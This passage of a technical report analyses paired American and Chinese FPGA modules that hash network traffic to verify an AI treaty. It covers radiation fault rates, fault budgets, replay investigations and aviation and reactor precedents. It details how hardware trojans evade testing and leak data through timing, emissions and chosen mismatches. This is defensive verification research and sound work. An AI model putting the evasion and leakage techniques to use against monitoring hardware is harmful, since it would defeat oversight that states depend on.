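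The third chip clearly improves the handling of accidental faults. *Trikarenos* (2024) reports a neutron-beam test of a chip in which three processor cores run the same program and vote. The cores could recover from every error the researchers observed.

A module could also use a third chip without giving it a vote. The American and Chinese chips would still have to agree before the module released any output, and the module would record the third chip's hash so that investigators could check it after a mismatch. In the auditing environment that Cankaya's overview proposes for checking stored data, the Prover, the Verifier and a third party each trust one of at least three computers, and nothing is released unless all the computers agree. Requiring unanimous agreement in the module would protect every party, but the third chip could then also stop the process.

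For hashing, the third chip is mainly a convenience. If the module has kept the message, any ordinary computer can show which chip was wrong.

### When one side stops the module

Under a two-out-of-two rule, either state can block the evidence by making its chip output a wrong hash or none at all. Whether this helps that state depends on what happens to the traffic while the evidence is blocked.

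If the link keeps running when the module stops, the Prover gains. A 100-gigabit link can carry a one-terabyte AI model out of the building in 80 seconds, so even a short gap in the record could hide a serious violation. If the link shuts down with the module, the Verifier gains, because its chip can interrupt the Prover's business. In a data centre serving millions of customers, the automatic lockdown that Aarne and Petrie mention would give a rival government great power to disrupt service.

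A sensible compromise is to keep a second paired module ready on the same link. If the first module reports a mismatch, the gateway briefly holds the traffic while the spare takes over. The link stops only if the spare also fails, which should almost never happen by accident. A saboteur could still cause mismatches in both modules, but the logged messages would show that chips from the same state had failed each time. This makes repeated sabotage hard to deny, though it doesn't help a Prover whose link is down during a crisis.

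### How often radiation would cause a mismatch

Cosmic rays create a low flux of neutrons in the atmosphere, and a neutron that hits a chip can flip a stored bit. Engineers call this a single-event upset. FPGAs are particularly vulnerable because they also store their circuits in memory. A flipped configuration bit can disconnect a wire or change a look-up table, and the circuit keeps producing errors until something repairs the bit.

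Engineers measure such faults in FIT, the number of failures in a billion hours of operation. Suppose each chip has 100 upsets per billion hours that change its output. With 10,000 modules of two chips each, the yearly total is:

20,000 chips × 8,760 hours × 100 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 17.5 mismatches

A single module would go about 570 years between mismatches. Most designers can ignore errors this rare, and AMD's *Reliability Estimation* notes that most designs include no protection against them. A treaty body monitoring 10,000 modules, however, would see a mismatch about every three weeks.

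The 100 FIT was only an illustration, but published measurements give similar figures. AMD's *SEU and Soft Error Rate Measurements* lists 5 FIT for each megabit of configuration memory in its UltraScale+ chips. In a typical design, only one upset in 20 changes what the circuit does, and AMD puts the worst case at one in ten. A chip with an assumed 200 megabits of configuration memory would have 1,000 upsets per billion hours, and between 50 and 100 of them would change what the circuit does.

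Keller and Wirthlin (2021), in *The Impact of Terrestrial Radiation on FPGAs in Data Centers*, measured wrong outputs directly by running seven applications on an older American FPGA, the 28-nanometre Stratix V, in a neutron beam at Los Alamos. The beam was about 250 million times as intense as natural neutron radiation in New York City. Scaled to New York's natural level, the chip's rate of returning wrong data without warning ranged from 10 to 243 FIT, depending on the application.

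| Basis for the rate | FIT per chip | Mismatches a year in 10,000 modules |
|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 100 | 17.5 |
| AMD UltraScale+, typical design | 50 | 8.8 |
| AMD UltraScale+, worst case | 100 | 17.5 |
| Stratix V, least affected application | 10 | 1.8 |
| Stratix V, most affected application | 243 | 42.6 |

These figures are all for American chips. Failure rates depend heavily on the age of the manufacturing process. AMD reports 40 to 74 FIT per megabit for its 28-nanometre families and 0.7 for its 7-nanometre one. If the Chinese chip came from an older process than its partner, it would probably cause more of the mismatches, but that would not be evidence that its maker was dishonest.

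The mismatch rate also depends on altitude. Denver receives 3.76 times as many neutrons as New York, so 10,000 modules there would have about 66 mismatches a year at the illustrative rate. Keller and Wirthlin also cite a large FPGA deployment where upsets were about eight times as frequent as the New York figure predicts, and they think the deployment's location explains the difference. The states would have to adjust the expected number of mismatches for each site.

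### Correcting errors before they become disputes

Error correction stores a few extra bits with each word of memory, so that the chip can find and repair a flipped bit when it reads the word. It is valuable for the buffers that hold traffic and hashes. AMD lists 15 FIT per megabit for UltraScale+ memory blocks, three times the rate for configuration memory, so a 10-megabit buffer without correction could add as much as 150 FIT. According to Altera's *SEU FIT Report*, this correction does not lower the rates for configuration memory or for flip-flops, the single-bit memories inside the logic.

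Engineers correct flipped bits in configuration memory by scrubbing, in which a background circuit reads through the memory and writes back the correct values. In tests, Keller and Wirthlin found that wrong outputs were 3 to 22 times rarer with scrubbing than they had estimated for faults that stayed in place. But one pass over the chip takes about 100 milliseconds, so an upset lasts 50 milliseconds on average. In that time, each of the module's chips computes about 21,000 hashes. If one of a chip's four hashing circuits is faulty, it could get about 5,000 of them wrong. The treaty should therefore count all the errors from one upset as a single event, because otherwise one neutron would use up a century's allowance of errors.

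Scrubbing repairs the circuit but not the wrong hashes, so the module has to compute them again. Keller and Wirthlin's test system first ran the application again, then reprogrammed the FPGA if the error persisted, and switched the power off and on if that failed too.

To retry, the module must keep the recent traffic. A tenth of a second at 100 gigabits per second is 1.25 gigabytes, which probably means adding separate memory chips. Each FPGA should have its own memory, because a saboteur who altered a shared one could make both FPGAs agree on a false hash. The module should also record the original mismatch when the retry succeeds. Otherwise an attacker could keep testing a trojan without leaving evidence.

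### Finding out what caused a mismatch

A logged mismatch shows only that two hashes differed. A neutron, a design bug, a defective chip or an attack could have caused it. Cankaya warns in the overview that a cheating state has less to fear from detection if it can pass off every anomaly as a malfunction, but that false alarms will soon destroy the agreement if the Verifier treats every malfunction as a violation. Cankaya wants the states to agree in advance on a procedure that ends by attributing the event to technical error or malice, but does not specify what it should contain.

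The procedure for handling a disagreement would include a fault budget, an agreed number of mismatches beyond which an investigation begins. Engineers already set similar budgets. AMD's *Understanding the Soft Error Mitigation Requirement* (2025) advises designers who are concerned about upsets to give each component a budget in FIT (failures per billion hours of operation). Cankaya's overview proposes an agreed fault rate, partly because a sabotaged chip can leak one bit with each deliberate fault.

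If the states expect 17.5 mismatches a year, chance alone will produce 30 or more in about one year in 250. They might agree to review all the modules once the count reaches 30. A limit for each module could be much stricter. There is only about a 1.5% chance that any of the 10,000 modules will have two random mismatches in the same year, so a second mismatch in the same module within a year deserves attention straight away.

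Cankaya and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the AI chips in a data centre. They estimate from failures during Meta's training of Llama 3 that a cluster of 200,000 chips should have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. A Prover that reported far more would look suspicious.

The budget's accuracy depends on the accuracy of the expected rate. Keller and Wirthlin found a 24-fold difference between applications on the same chip, so the states should test both FPGAs in a neutron beam with the actual treaty bitstreams loaded. Each vendor's chip would then have its own allowance.

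The other part would be a replay. For each mismatch, the module would save the block of traffic, both hashes and the state of the chips. The traffic may contain customers' data, so the replay should happen in a secure facility at the Prover's site. Investigators would first hash the block on an ordinary computer to see which FPGA was wrong. They would then rerun the block on that FPGA and on spare chips of the same model, taken from a stock that both states guard.

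If the original chip now gives the right hash, a random upset is the likely cause, especially if the scrubbing log shows a flipped bit at the same moment. But the log is weak evidence because it comes from the suspect chip's own circuitry.

If the original chip fails again and the spares do not, something is wrong with that chip, possibly a manufacturing defect. Facebook's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) describes hardware faults that corrupt results only for particular data and are hard to debug. A trojan or later tampering could look the same, so a laboratory would have to examine the chip.

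If all the spares fail in the same way, the cause is in the design, the toolchain or the whole production run. Investigators can check for a bug by simulating the source design on the same block. If the simulation gives the right hash, they would suspect the vendor's tools or silicon.

A trojan designed to act only once would pass the replay and look like a neutron strike. The states could not settle such a case from the logs, but the budget would limit how often an attacker could get away with it. Since one compromised chip cannot release a hash under the two-out-of-two rule, each attempt would gain the attacker only a brief interruption or a leaked bit.

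The states would also need to agree on steps for a more intrusive investigation than the replay. They might replace the module, seal the old one with both sides present, and then examine its enclosures, fibres and maintenance records. If this did not settle the matter, they could open the suspect chip and a random sample from the same batch, but only after completing the replay and every electrical test. The states should keep joint custody of the parts throughout, because neither would be convinced by evidence from a chip that the other had held alone.

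## Which trojans a comparison catches and which it misses

Each of these investigations begins with a mismatch, so it can only find a trojan that makes the two chips produce different outputs, such as one that forges a hash on only one chip. It will miss a trojan that forges the same hash on both chips, or one that steals data while the chip computes every hash correctly.

### Time bombs and cheat codes

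A trojan has to get through testing before it can do any harm. *Trojan-Resilience without Cryptography* (Chakraborty, Dziembowski and colleagues, 2021) considers two kinds that can pass testing. A time bomb makes the chip deviate from correct behavior only after a set number of uses. A cheat code makes it deviate only on inputs the attacker has chosen.

Suppose engineers test a single chip by hashing a million random blocks and checking the results on an ordinary computer. A time bomb set for the two-millionth block will always pass. The paper proves that no test of limited length protects a single chip against this. Saving the test results and repeating some of the blocks later doesn't help, because the trojan could store the test blocks and keep hashing those correctly while producing wrong hashes for almost everything else.

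Time bombs work because the chip can count how often it has been used. If the chip had no memory and its trojan gave wrong hashes for one block in 10,000, a million random tests would almost certainly find the trojan. But an FPGA has plenty of places for a counter. *Design and Validation for FPGA Trust under Hardware Trojan Attacks* (Mal-Sarkar, Karam and colleagues, 2016) describes one in the chip's clock-management circuitry that could eventually speed up the clock until the logic fails. The attacker would not need to know what the FPGA was for, so buying from ordinary stock would not prevent this attack.

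A trojan triggered by a cheat code can pass the test even on a chip without memory. If the code is one particular 64-bit pattern, trying all of the about 18 billion billion possibilities at a million a second would take more than half a million years.

In a paired module, the engineers don't have to find either kind of trojan in advance. The first time one chip produces a false hash, the clean chip produces the correct one and the comparator blocks both, no matter how rare the trigger was or how long the trojan had been dormant. But the comparison can't detect a trojan that has not yet activated, so years of matching hashes do not prove that both chips are clean.

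### When both chips carry the same trojan

An attacker who has altered both chips can make them forge the same hash at the same time. How likely anyone is to compromise both vendors is a separate question. Chakraborty and colleagues consider the worst case, in which one attacker designs every chip, and ask what a comparison can still catch.

Time bombs are fairly easy to disrupt. Suppose both chips are set to start forging at their five-millionth block. Before installation, the engineers test one chip on a secret random number of blocks, say 371,204, and leave the other untested. The tested chip will then start forging 371,204 blocks before the other, and its first forgery will cause a mismatch.

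The attacker could try to avoid detection by forging hashes only occasionally. Chakraborty and colleagues show that if the random test length can be anything up to T blocks, and more than 4/T of the hashes are false, the checks will find an average of at least one discrepancy. If T is one million, the threshold is four false hashes per million. This result covers trojans that count their uses but store nothing about earlier inputs.

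Restarts and numbered marker frames would both weaken the defence in a treaty module. A counter in ordinary logic starts again from zero when the power goes off, so the engineers would have to run a new random number of test blocks on one chip after every start-up. The marker frames, which keep the chips in step, are a bigger problem because they give both chips the same count, and a trojan that read the block numbers would not need its own counter.

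Cheat codes are harder to disrupt, because the two chips in a paired module always receive the same input. A single trigger could permanently switch both to forging, and their outputs would still agree. To prevent this, Chakraborty and colleagues use twelve copies of the circuit in three groups of four. For each input, a random bit decides which copies receive the same data. A copy that has received the trigger will soon be compared with one that has not, and if it has started forging, the two will disagree. The engineers also test six of the copies for a random length of time, which deals with time bombs.

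For this twelve-copy design, the paper proves that an attacker who forges much more than a 1/T share of the outputs will almost certainly be caught. The circuits are ordinary, with no added cryptography, and the trusted part only routes inputs and checks whether outputs are equal. But the circuit must carry nothing over from one input to the next, and the inputs must be independent random draws from the same distribution. Hashing meets the first condition if every block starts from the same internal state.

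The paper's proof uses twelve copies, and the paper conjectures that two are enough. Unlike in a paired module, the controller in the two-copy design normally sends each input to only one chip, chosen at random, and uses that chip's answer. It sends the input to both chips only occasionally, for instance once in a thousand inputs when T is a million. The conjecture is false if the controller always uses both chips, because a shared cheat code would then change both chips' answers in the same way and the answers would still match.

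Occasional comparison would be a poor choice for a treaty. If only one chip were compromised, it could release about 500 forged hashes, on average, before a comparison caught it. A paired module that checks every hash would stop the first forged hash, but it has no reliable protection against a cheat code shared by both chips.

### What a test leaves open

No design that only compares unmodified circuits can do much better than the 1/T limit. The attacker can pick a small random set of inputs and make every chip give the same false answer to them. The chips' outputs will still match, so the trojans can be caught only if the initial test happens to include one of those inputs.

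If a trojan gives false answers on a share w of all inputs, and the engineers test m chips on T random inputs each, the chance of missing it is (1 − w)^(mT). The table gives the results for two chips and a million tests on each, assuming the module is on a fast link and computes a million hashes a second.

| Share of inputs with a false hash | Chance that testing misses it | False hashes a day |
|---|---|---|
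| 1 in 100,000 | 2 in a billion | 864,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 14% | 86,400 |
| 1 in 10 million | 82% | 8,640 |
| 1 in 100 million | 98% | 864 |

Testing for longer would improve the test. A million tests take only one second at this speed, so in a month the engineers could test each chip on about 2.6 trillion blocks. A trojan would then have to produce no more than roughly one false hash a month to have a reasonable chance of passing.

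These figures show what an attacker can always achieve. The proven guarantee against anything worse is much looser, because "about 1/T" leaves out a large constant. For two chips with trojans that only count their uses, the proof by Chakraborty and colleagues does not rule out a 10% chance of escaping detection while forging up to about 77,000/T of the hashes, which is 7.7% with a million tests. Chakraborty and colleagues did not try to find the best constants, so the real protection may be much stronger, but the proof does not guarantee a limit of one in a million.

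Each state could also keep testing the module after installation by occasionally feeding it blocks whose hashes it had computed in advance. If both chips had switched permanently to forging, the next such block would expose them. Chakraborty and colleagues mention a similar idea, saving a few known answers from the test phase for later audits, but do not analyse it.

### A Prover who chooses the traffic

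With independent inputs, even a successful trojan would be of little use to a cheating state, because its false hashes would fall on random blocks and each would cover only a few microseconds of traffic. Even with the largest blocks in the earlier example, hiding the transfer of a one-terabyte AI model would require about 4.4 million false hashes, which would take 370,000 years at one a month.

But a treaty module's inputs are the Prover's own traffic, so they are not independent. If the Prover knew the cheat code, it could send the trigger just before the traffic it wanted to hide. Random testing would have had almost no chance of finding the trigger, and the 1/T limit would no longer apply.

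Chakraborty and colleagues suggest informally that the independence condition can be relaxed a little, so that the inputs need only avoid recognisable types of data that are rare overall but come in bursts. Ordinary data-centre traffic would often break even this weaker condition. A customer might upload an unusual file and send it again a minute later, and a Prover could create a burst deliberately. Using twelve chips instead of two would not solve this, because the proof for twelve relies on the same condition.

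One way to defeat cheat codes is to hide the inputs from the chips. *Time-Modulated Hardware Trojans*, by Momin, Bronchain and Standaert, summarises a 2016 design by Dziembowski and colleagues that does this. A trusted controller splits each input into three random-looking shares and sends each share to a different chip. No chip can recognise a cheat code, because none receives the real input. The three chips compute the answer together by exchanging messages through the controller, and several such groups vote on the result.

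The engineers first test each chip up to t times, and the module then runs for n uses. With λ trios of chips, the chance of a wrong result is at most (n/t)^(λ/2). Ten trios (30 chips) that run for a tenth of the maximum test length have at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of giving a wrong result. At that ratio, a module tested for up to a month could run for only three days before it needed new chips. It would also be slow. Momin and colleagues cite a version for encryption that reached 55 megabits per second, about 1,800 times too slow for a 100-gigabit link.

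Even this guarantee covers only digital trojans, which communicate through the chip's normal inputs and outputs. Momin and colleagues show that it does not cover trojans with physical triggers, such as the timing of messages.

A paired module is a strong defence against forgery when at least one of its chips is free of trojans. If both chips have trojans, the module offers little protection against a Prover who can trigger them, and adding more chips from the same two vendors would not change that.

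### Earlier systems built from untrusted chips

Engineers compared untrusted processors long before anyone proposed treaty modules for AI. *SAFER PATH* (Beaumont, Hopkins and Newby, 2012) describes a computer for the Australian military, which had to use commercial chips that it could not check for trojans. The computer runs the same program on three processors and allows a memory read or write only if at least two of them request it.

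The prototype had 30 identical processor cores on one FPGA, in ten banks of three. Beaumont and colleagues simulated a trojan by making one core in a bank request something different, and the program continued correctly every time. When they altered two cores in the same way, the false request went through. When all three cores differed, the system reset itself. These results are what one would expect from simple majority voting. The researchers did not test whether different makers' chips fail independently, since all the cores were copies of one design. They assumed that a finished system would use processors from independent designers and factories.

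The trusted part of their system was fairly small. The voting and switching circuits for all 30 cores used 1,096 of the FPGA's look-up tables, compared with 2,516 for a single core. Voting also did not slow the system down.

Mal-Sarkar and colleagues applied the idea to trojans in FPGAs. Ordinary triple redundancy more than triples a circuit's area and keeps all three copies running. Their version, adapted triple modular redundancy, runs only two copies and compares their outputs. If the outputs differ, the circuit pauses briefly while a third copy starts up and an arbiter finds which copy is faulty. They report that this uses considerably less power than ordinary triple redundancy and is at least as secure. They also point out that two copies are enough to detect a trojan and stop its output from spreading, which is the principle of the two-out-of-two rule.

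Their design puts all the copies on one FPGA, so the manufacturer could have put identical trojans under both active copies. They acknowledge that the comparison would then fail, so they build the copies differently, for example by telling the toolchain to make one small and the other fast. This makes the two unlikely to set off the same trojan at once. It helps against a trojan triggered by activity on particular wires or memory cells, but would do little against one triggered by a pattern in the incoming data, which both copies receive.

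A design from the same year is closer to a treaty module because it uses circuits from several vendors. Alanwar, Aboelnaga and colleagues (2016), in *Dynamic FPGA Detection and Protection of Hardware Trojan*, run at least three vendors' versions of a circuit on one FPGA and take a majority vote. The system allows each version a few errors, since an occasional error may be an ordinary bug. If a version exceeds that limit, the system declares it infected and replaces it while the rest of the FPGA keeps running.

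Some versions of their system save space by comparing short checksums of the outputs. The checksum is meant to catch accidental errors, and an attacker can construct false data with the same checksum as the real data. The comparator in a paired module should check all 256 bits of each hash.

*Software Variants for Hardware Trojan Detection and Resilience in COTS Processors* (Hasan, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) describes a later attempt to get a similar benefit from a single processor. A compiler produces several versions of a program that do the same job with different instructions. The processor runs two versions in turn and compares the results, then runs a third if they differ. A trojan with a complicated trigger is unlikely to activate in the same way twice, and in the paper's tests the method caught most of the trojans that briefly corrupted a result. It is weaker against simple triggers,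 which are likely to occur in both versions. It would not satisfy two rival states, because every version still runs on one maker's chip.

Hasan and colleagues also list a type of trojan that neither testing nor comparison covers. It leaks data all the time and never changes an output.

### Why a second chip makes secrecy harder

The module gives correct evidence if at least one chip is free of trojans, but it keeps the traffic secret only if both are. Each FPGA receives a full copy of the traffic, so either one could leak it. If each chip independently had a 1% chance of carrying a trojan, the chance that both carried one would be 1 in 10,000, but the chance that at least one did would be about 1 in 50.

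The Prover bears most of this extra risk. If China is the Prover and the module contains only a Chinese chip, China has little reason to fear that the module will spy on it for the United States. Adding the American chip gives a rival's hardware access to the traffic.

The comparison blocks the easiest way to leak data, which is through the hash output. An American chip working alone could fill its 107 megabits per second of hash output with stolen data and send out a terabyte in about 21 hours. In a paired module, changing one bit of a hash causes a mismatch. A spying trojan must therefore leave the hashes correct and use another channel, or cause mismatches on purpose.

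**Timing.** A chip could leak data by sending each hash slightly early or late. If the Verifier could tell the difference, 417,000 hashes a second would leak 417,000 bits a second, or a terabyte in about seven months. The module's fixed schedule removes this signal, especially if the Prover's own re-timer sets the schedule. The re-timer needs a buffer large enough to absorb ordinary delays. If a chip still misses its place in the schedule, the module should count that as a fault, so that the limits on faults apply.

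Sending less often also slows leaks. If the module sent one signed root a second, and the timing of each root could carry one bit, leaking a terabyte would take about 250,000 years.

**Emissions.** A trojan can also leak data by varying the chip's power use or radio emissions. Mal-Sarkar and colleagues describe trojans that hide a secret key in tiny power variations spread over many clock cycles. Mavroudis and colleagues add sound and light as possible channels. Comparing hashes cannot detect any of these leaks, because the chip still computes every hash correctly.

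The main defence is to isolate the module. A metal enclosure blocks most radio signals, filters smooth out the power supply, and optical fibres carry the data without an electrical connection. The trojan's signal also needs a receiver. Because the Prover controls the building, the most likely place to hide one is in the Verifier's equipment, which should stand well away from the module and have a separate power supply. Measuring the chip's emissions in a laboratory would help but would not be conclusive, since the trojan might not transmit until after installation.

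In TrustGuard, by Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues, a sentry bridges a physical gap between the untrusted processor and the outside world. Even with a sentry like this, the module needs shielding against unintended connections, because the sentry controls only the intended ones.

### Leaking data through mismatches

A dishonest chip can also leak data by deliberately giving a wrong hash, because the mismatch is a signal if the Verifier notices it. Cankaya's overview counts each such fault as one leaked bit.

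That figure is right if the Verifier learns only whether a particular hash failed, but it is too low if the chip can choose which hash to spoil and the Verifier learns which one it was. A module handles about 13 trillion blocks a year at the rate in the earlier example, so picking one of them conveys about 44 bits. Three such mismatches could reveal a 128-bit encryption key. The fault budget for 10,000 modules would allow that many, since radiation alone is expected to cause about 17 mismatches a year across them.

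Leaking a terabyte this way would take about 180 billion mismatches at 44 bits each, so large thefts are not feasible. Fault limits therefore protect an AI model or a large store of customer data very well, but they don't protect a password or a key that passes through the link.

The module can reduce the leak by hiding the exact time of each mismatch from the Verifier. If a retry succeeds, the correct hash can still go out on schedule, so the Verifier sees no gap. The module could then report only the week of the mismatch, which conveys fewer than six bits. This makes investigations harder, because inspectors need the exact block for a replay and could memorise its fourteen-digit number. To keep the number from them, the states could have sealed equipment carry out the replay and show only which chip was wrong.

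Chakraborty and colleagues warn that when all the chips are compromised, false outputs can contain secrets even if they make up only a 1/T share of the total. They propose running several independent groups of chips and combining the results with XOR, so that one correct result masks the others. With three groups and about a billion tests, they estimate a 1 in 2^90 chance that all three would be wrong together, though they have not proved this. The method works for values that only need to look random, but it would not work for hashes, which have to match the data.

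### Splitting secrets between the chips

SAFER PATH moves a program from one bank of processors to another as it runs, because a processor cannot leak data that it never had. In one test, the program expanded a 128-bit encryption key into the longer set of keys that the cipher needs, and switched banks after every 32 bits. No processor held more than 32 bits of the result at a time. The switching made the program about 2.3 times slower. SAFER PATH also warns that the programmer must assign the same parts of a key to the same processors each time, or one processor could gradually collect the whole key.

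Secret sharing gives stronger protection. In a simple two-chip version, one chip holds a random string and the other holds the XOR of that string with the secret. Either string alone looks completely random, and recovering the secret requires both. Myst, the device with 120 security chips, splits its cryptographic keys in a similar way.

Myst took about 517 milliseconds to sign and about 119 to decrypt, regardless of how many chips shared the key. Creating a key was slower because the chips had to exchange messages, and each additional chip added about 90 milliseconds. With its 120 chips divided into 40 groups of three, the device produced 77 signatures a second. Even these slow smart-card chips could keep up with a treaty module that signs one root a second.

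However, Myst's low overhead applies to keys, and the main secret in a treaty module is the traffic. Mavroudis and colleagues note that systems that simply repeat a computation on several chips do not protect confidential data, and a paired module hashes the traffic this way. To protect the traffic, the module would have to split it into shares and compute its hash from them without letting either chip see the original.

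Doing this for SHA3-256 would require the chips to exchange a lot of data. Each chip can apply XOR operations to its own share, but the chips have to communicate for AND operations. Each run of the scrambling function handles 1,088 bits of traffic and has 24 rounds of 1,600 AND operations, or 38,400 in total. At 100 gigabits per second, that comes to 3.5 trillion AND operations a second. Even if each one required a chip to send just one bit, the chip would have to send 35 times as much data as the link itself carries.

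Splitting the traffic would also require an electronic device that receives all of it in plain form, and both states would have to trust that device not to leak. A passive optical splitter can't do the job because it gives both chips the same signal. For the near future, it makes more sense to split the signing keys and rely on shielding, fixed schedules and fault limits to keep the traffic from getting out.

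## Dissimilar hardware in aircraft, reactors and nuclear safeguards

Comparing chips to catch trojans has mostly been done in laboratories, but airliners and reactor designs already use dissimilar chips to guard against unintentional design flaws. Extra copies of one chip protect against random breakdowns but not against a flaw in its design, because every copy has the same flaw. When a shared flaw makes the copies fail together, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

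Intel's Pentium processor had a well-known flaw of this kind. In 1994 a mathematician found that it got some divisions wrong. For example, it calculated 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as about 1.33374, when the answer is about 1.33382. Three Pentiums voting on the result would all have given the same wrong answer, but checking it against another maker's processor would have shown a discrepancy.

### The Boeing 777

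The Boeing 777 is a fly-by-wire airliner, meaning that computers turn the pilot's control movements into movements of the wing and tail surfaces. According to FlightGlobal, four electronic units read sensors on the pilot's controls and on the actuators that move the surfaces. They send the readings over three data buses to three primary flight computers, which calculate how each surface should move. The computers send commands back over the same buses, and the electronic units convert them into analogue signals for the actuators.

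All three flight computers have the same design, and each contains three sets of microprocessors, one from each of three makes. A flaw in one make would affect one set in each computer and leave the other two correct. If Boeing had instead given each computer its own make of processor, the same flaw would have affected one whole computer. Mixing the makes inside each computer lets it detect the disagreement itself, before a wrong command reaches the bus, and means airlines need to stock only one kind of spare. A paired module would have the same advantages, because every module could be identical, with both makes of chip inside.

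It is less clear whether the three makes of processor ran the same program. In a 1996 online discussion among Ada programmers, one engineer recalled that Boeing had compiled a single source program with three different compilers for three different processors. Harbaugh, replying to him, remembered reading that the processors were programmed in three different languages. Both wrote from memory, so the single source program is plausible but not established.

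If the 777 ran three versions of one source program, each built with a different compiler for a different processor, it is the closest precedent for running one source design on an American and a Chinese FPGA. Comparing the versions would catch a flaw in one processor or compiler, but all three would contain any mistake in the source program.

There are good engineering reasons to accept that weakness. Three separately written programs take much more work to write and review. They also disagree when nothing is wrong, because each team interprets an ambiguous specification in its own way. A treaty module would have this problem with details such as Ethernet padding. If the teams take their questions to the same specification writers, the programs become more alike and lose some of the independence that justified the extra work.

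Comparing results is harder in an aircraft than in a hashing module, where the hashes can be checked for an exact match. A command to a control surface is a number, such as an angle, and computers that read the sensors at slightly different moments will calculate slightly different angles. Engineers therefore have to allow a tolerance or use a rule such as taking the middle value.

The 777 also has a backup that doesn't depend on any processor. A newspaper article quoted in the same online discussion describes cables from the cockpit to some of the spoilers and part of the tail, which let the pilot glide straight and level if the whole electrical system shuts down. A treaty module has no mechanical substitute for its chips, because hashing the traffic on a fast network link requires electronics.

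### Airbus and the problem of shared inputs

Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners carry two types of flight-control computer, with different processors and different software. Inside each computer, a command channel and a monitoring channel separately calculate the order for a control surface. If their results differ by more than a set amount for too long, the computer disconnects itself and another takes over.

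*Airbus Fly-by-Wire* (Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris) distinguishes safety, which means that such a system must not output erroneous signals, from availability, which means that it must keep working. The comparison inside each computer mainly provides safety, and the additional computers provide availability. In a treaty module with a spare on the same link, the comparison likewise mainly provides safety and the spare provides availability.

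Separately written software gives Airbus some protection against programming mistakes that a single source program would spread to every processor. Two states could take the same approach by each writing its own hashing design from a shared specification. Hashing is simple enough to make this practical, and the published SHA3-256 standard leaves little room for interpretation. The rules for dividing traffic into blocks would need much more care because they would be new.

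Neither approach helps if the input is wrong. Johnson and Holloway analysed an incident on 1 August 2005, when a Boeing 777-200 flying from Australia to Malaysia on autopilot suffered a serious upset. Australian investigators found a software anomaly in the unit that supplies the aircraft with air and motion data. The anomaly let in readings from an accelerometer already known to be faulty, and the primary flight computer and the autopilot then used them. Dissimilar processors cannot catch such an error, because they will all make the same correct calculation from the same bad data.

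A paired module has a similar weak point where the traffic enters. If the Prover diverts some traffic around the optical splitter, both FPGAs will correctly hash the traffic they receive, and the hashes will match. The Verifier needs some other way to check that the module receives all the traffic on the link.

### Two kinds of FPGA in one reactor

The closest hardware precedent is the protection system for a small reactor designed by the American company NuScale. A protection system monitors quantities such as pressure, temperature and neutron flux, and shuts down (or "trips") the reactor if any crosses a limit. NuScale's system uses FPGAs, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) examined whether one flaw could disable all of them.

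The NRC's *Safety Evaluation by the Office of New Reactors* covers the general platform, which NuScale developed with another American company, Rock Creek Innovations. The platform must use at least two different FPGA technologies. One is a static random-access memory (SRAM) chip, which loses its configuration without power and reloads it from external memory at every start. The other is a flash or one-time-programmable chip, which keeps its configuration on the chip without power, so a fault in the SRAM chip's start-up loading, for example, should not affect it. The two technologies also require different development tools.

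The system has four separate groups of sensors and logic, called A, B, C and D. Each group votes on whether the reactor should trip. Two sets of equipment, called divisions, count the votes, and either can trip the reactor when at least two groups vote for it. Groups A and C and the first division use one FPGA technology, while groups B and D and the second division use the other, according to *Instrumentation and Controls*, the NRC's 2025 evaluation of a complete NuScale design. The table shows how the four groups would vote if every chip of one technology failed in the same way.

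| Situation | Groups calling for a trip | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real emergency, all chips work | 4 | Reactor trips |
| Real emergency, one technology misses it | 2 | Reactor trips |
| No emergency, one technology raises a false alarm | 2 | Reactor trips unnecessarily |
| Real emergency, both technologies miss it | 0 | No automatic trip |

The two technologies must be split evenly among the groups. If three groups used the same technology and it missed an emergency, only the fourth would signal a trip, and one vote is not enough. If a trip required three votes, an even split would also fail, because only two groups would signal.

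This voting rule protects against failure in much the same way as the two-out-of-two rule in a paired module, though the rules look quite different. Either technology can put the reactor into its safe state by tripping it, so a dangerous failure requires both to be wrong. In a paired module, the safe state is to release nothing, and either chip can cause that. Both systems accept unnecessary stops in return for protection against the worse failure. NuScale had to show that an unnecessary activation of its safety equipment would stay within the limits of the plant's safety analysis.

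The reactor groups don't need to produce identical measurements, because each vote is only a yes or no. Two pressure readings can differ slightly and still lead to the same vote. The groups don't have to run in sync either. The protection system must act within one second, and the safety analysis assumes delays of 2 to 150 seconds. A paired module tolerates much smaller timing differences, so it needs block numbers and buffers.

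### What the reactor's designers kept simple

A small circuit at the end of the chain selects which commands reach the valves and breakers. It accepts automatic signals from the FPGAs and manual ones from switches in the control room, and gives priority to the protective action. NuScale builds this circuit from discrete components, and the NRC agreed that it is not vulnerable to a software common-cause failure. This is a useful precedent for a comparator built from separate logic gates, but the NRC's agreement covers only mistakes in programmable logic, not sabotage by a rival state.

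Each safety module in the reactor system also runs three copies of its calculation on one FPGA and compares them under a two-out-of-three rule. This helps with random faults, but the NRC said that redundancy at this level could not resolve vulnerabilities to common-cause failure. A treaty body should take the same view of repeated hashing circuits on one FPGA, which may correct a flipped bit but are no substitute for the other state's chip.

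The reactor system also tests itself continuously. Its input circuits measure known reference voltages between real sensor readings, which reveals a converter that has drifted or failed. Test blocks with known hashes would serve the same purpose in a paired module, but they would have to look like normal traffic, or a trojan could detect them and produce correct results only during tests.

### Which differences earned credit

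If a common-cause failure could disable a safety function, NRC policy requires a diverse way to provide the protection, with documented reasons to think the same failure is unlikely to affect it. Designers do not have to prove that the two systems will never fail together. They divide the plant's control equipment into blocks, identify the differences between them, and then assume that each block fails in turn.

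NuScale's analysis uses six kinds of difference. The table compares how they apply to its reactor and to a paired module that uses one source design.

| Kind of difference | NuScale's reactor | Paired module |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Two FPGA technologies | Two vendors' FPGAs, possibly of the same technology |
| Design | Different chip architectures | Different chip architectures |
| Software | Different development tools, and different logic for different jobs | Different toolchains, but the same source design |
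| Function | Separate modules watch different conditions, such as pressure and reactor power | None, as both chips hash the same traffic |
| Signal | Different physical measurements, and both automatic and manual controls | None, as both chips receive copies of the same light |
| People | Different teams for the FPGA systems and the ordinary plant controls | Different chip and toolchain makers, but the same source-design team |

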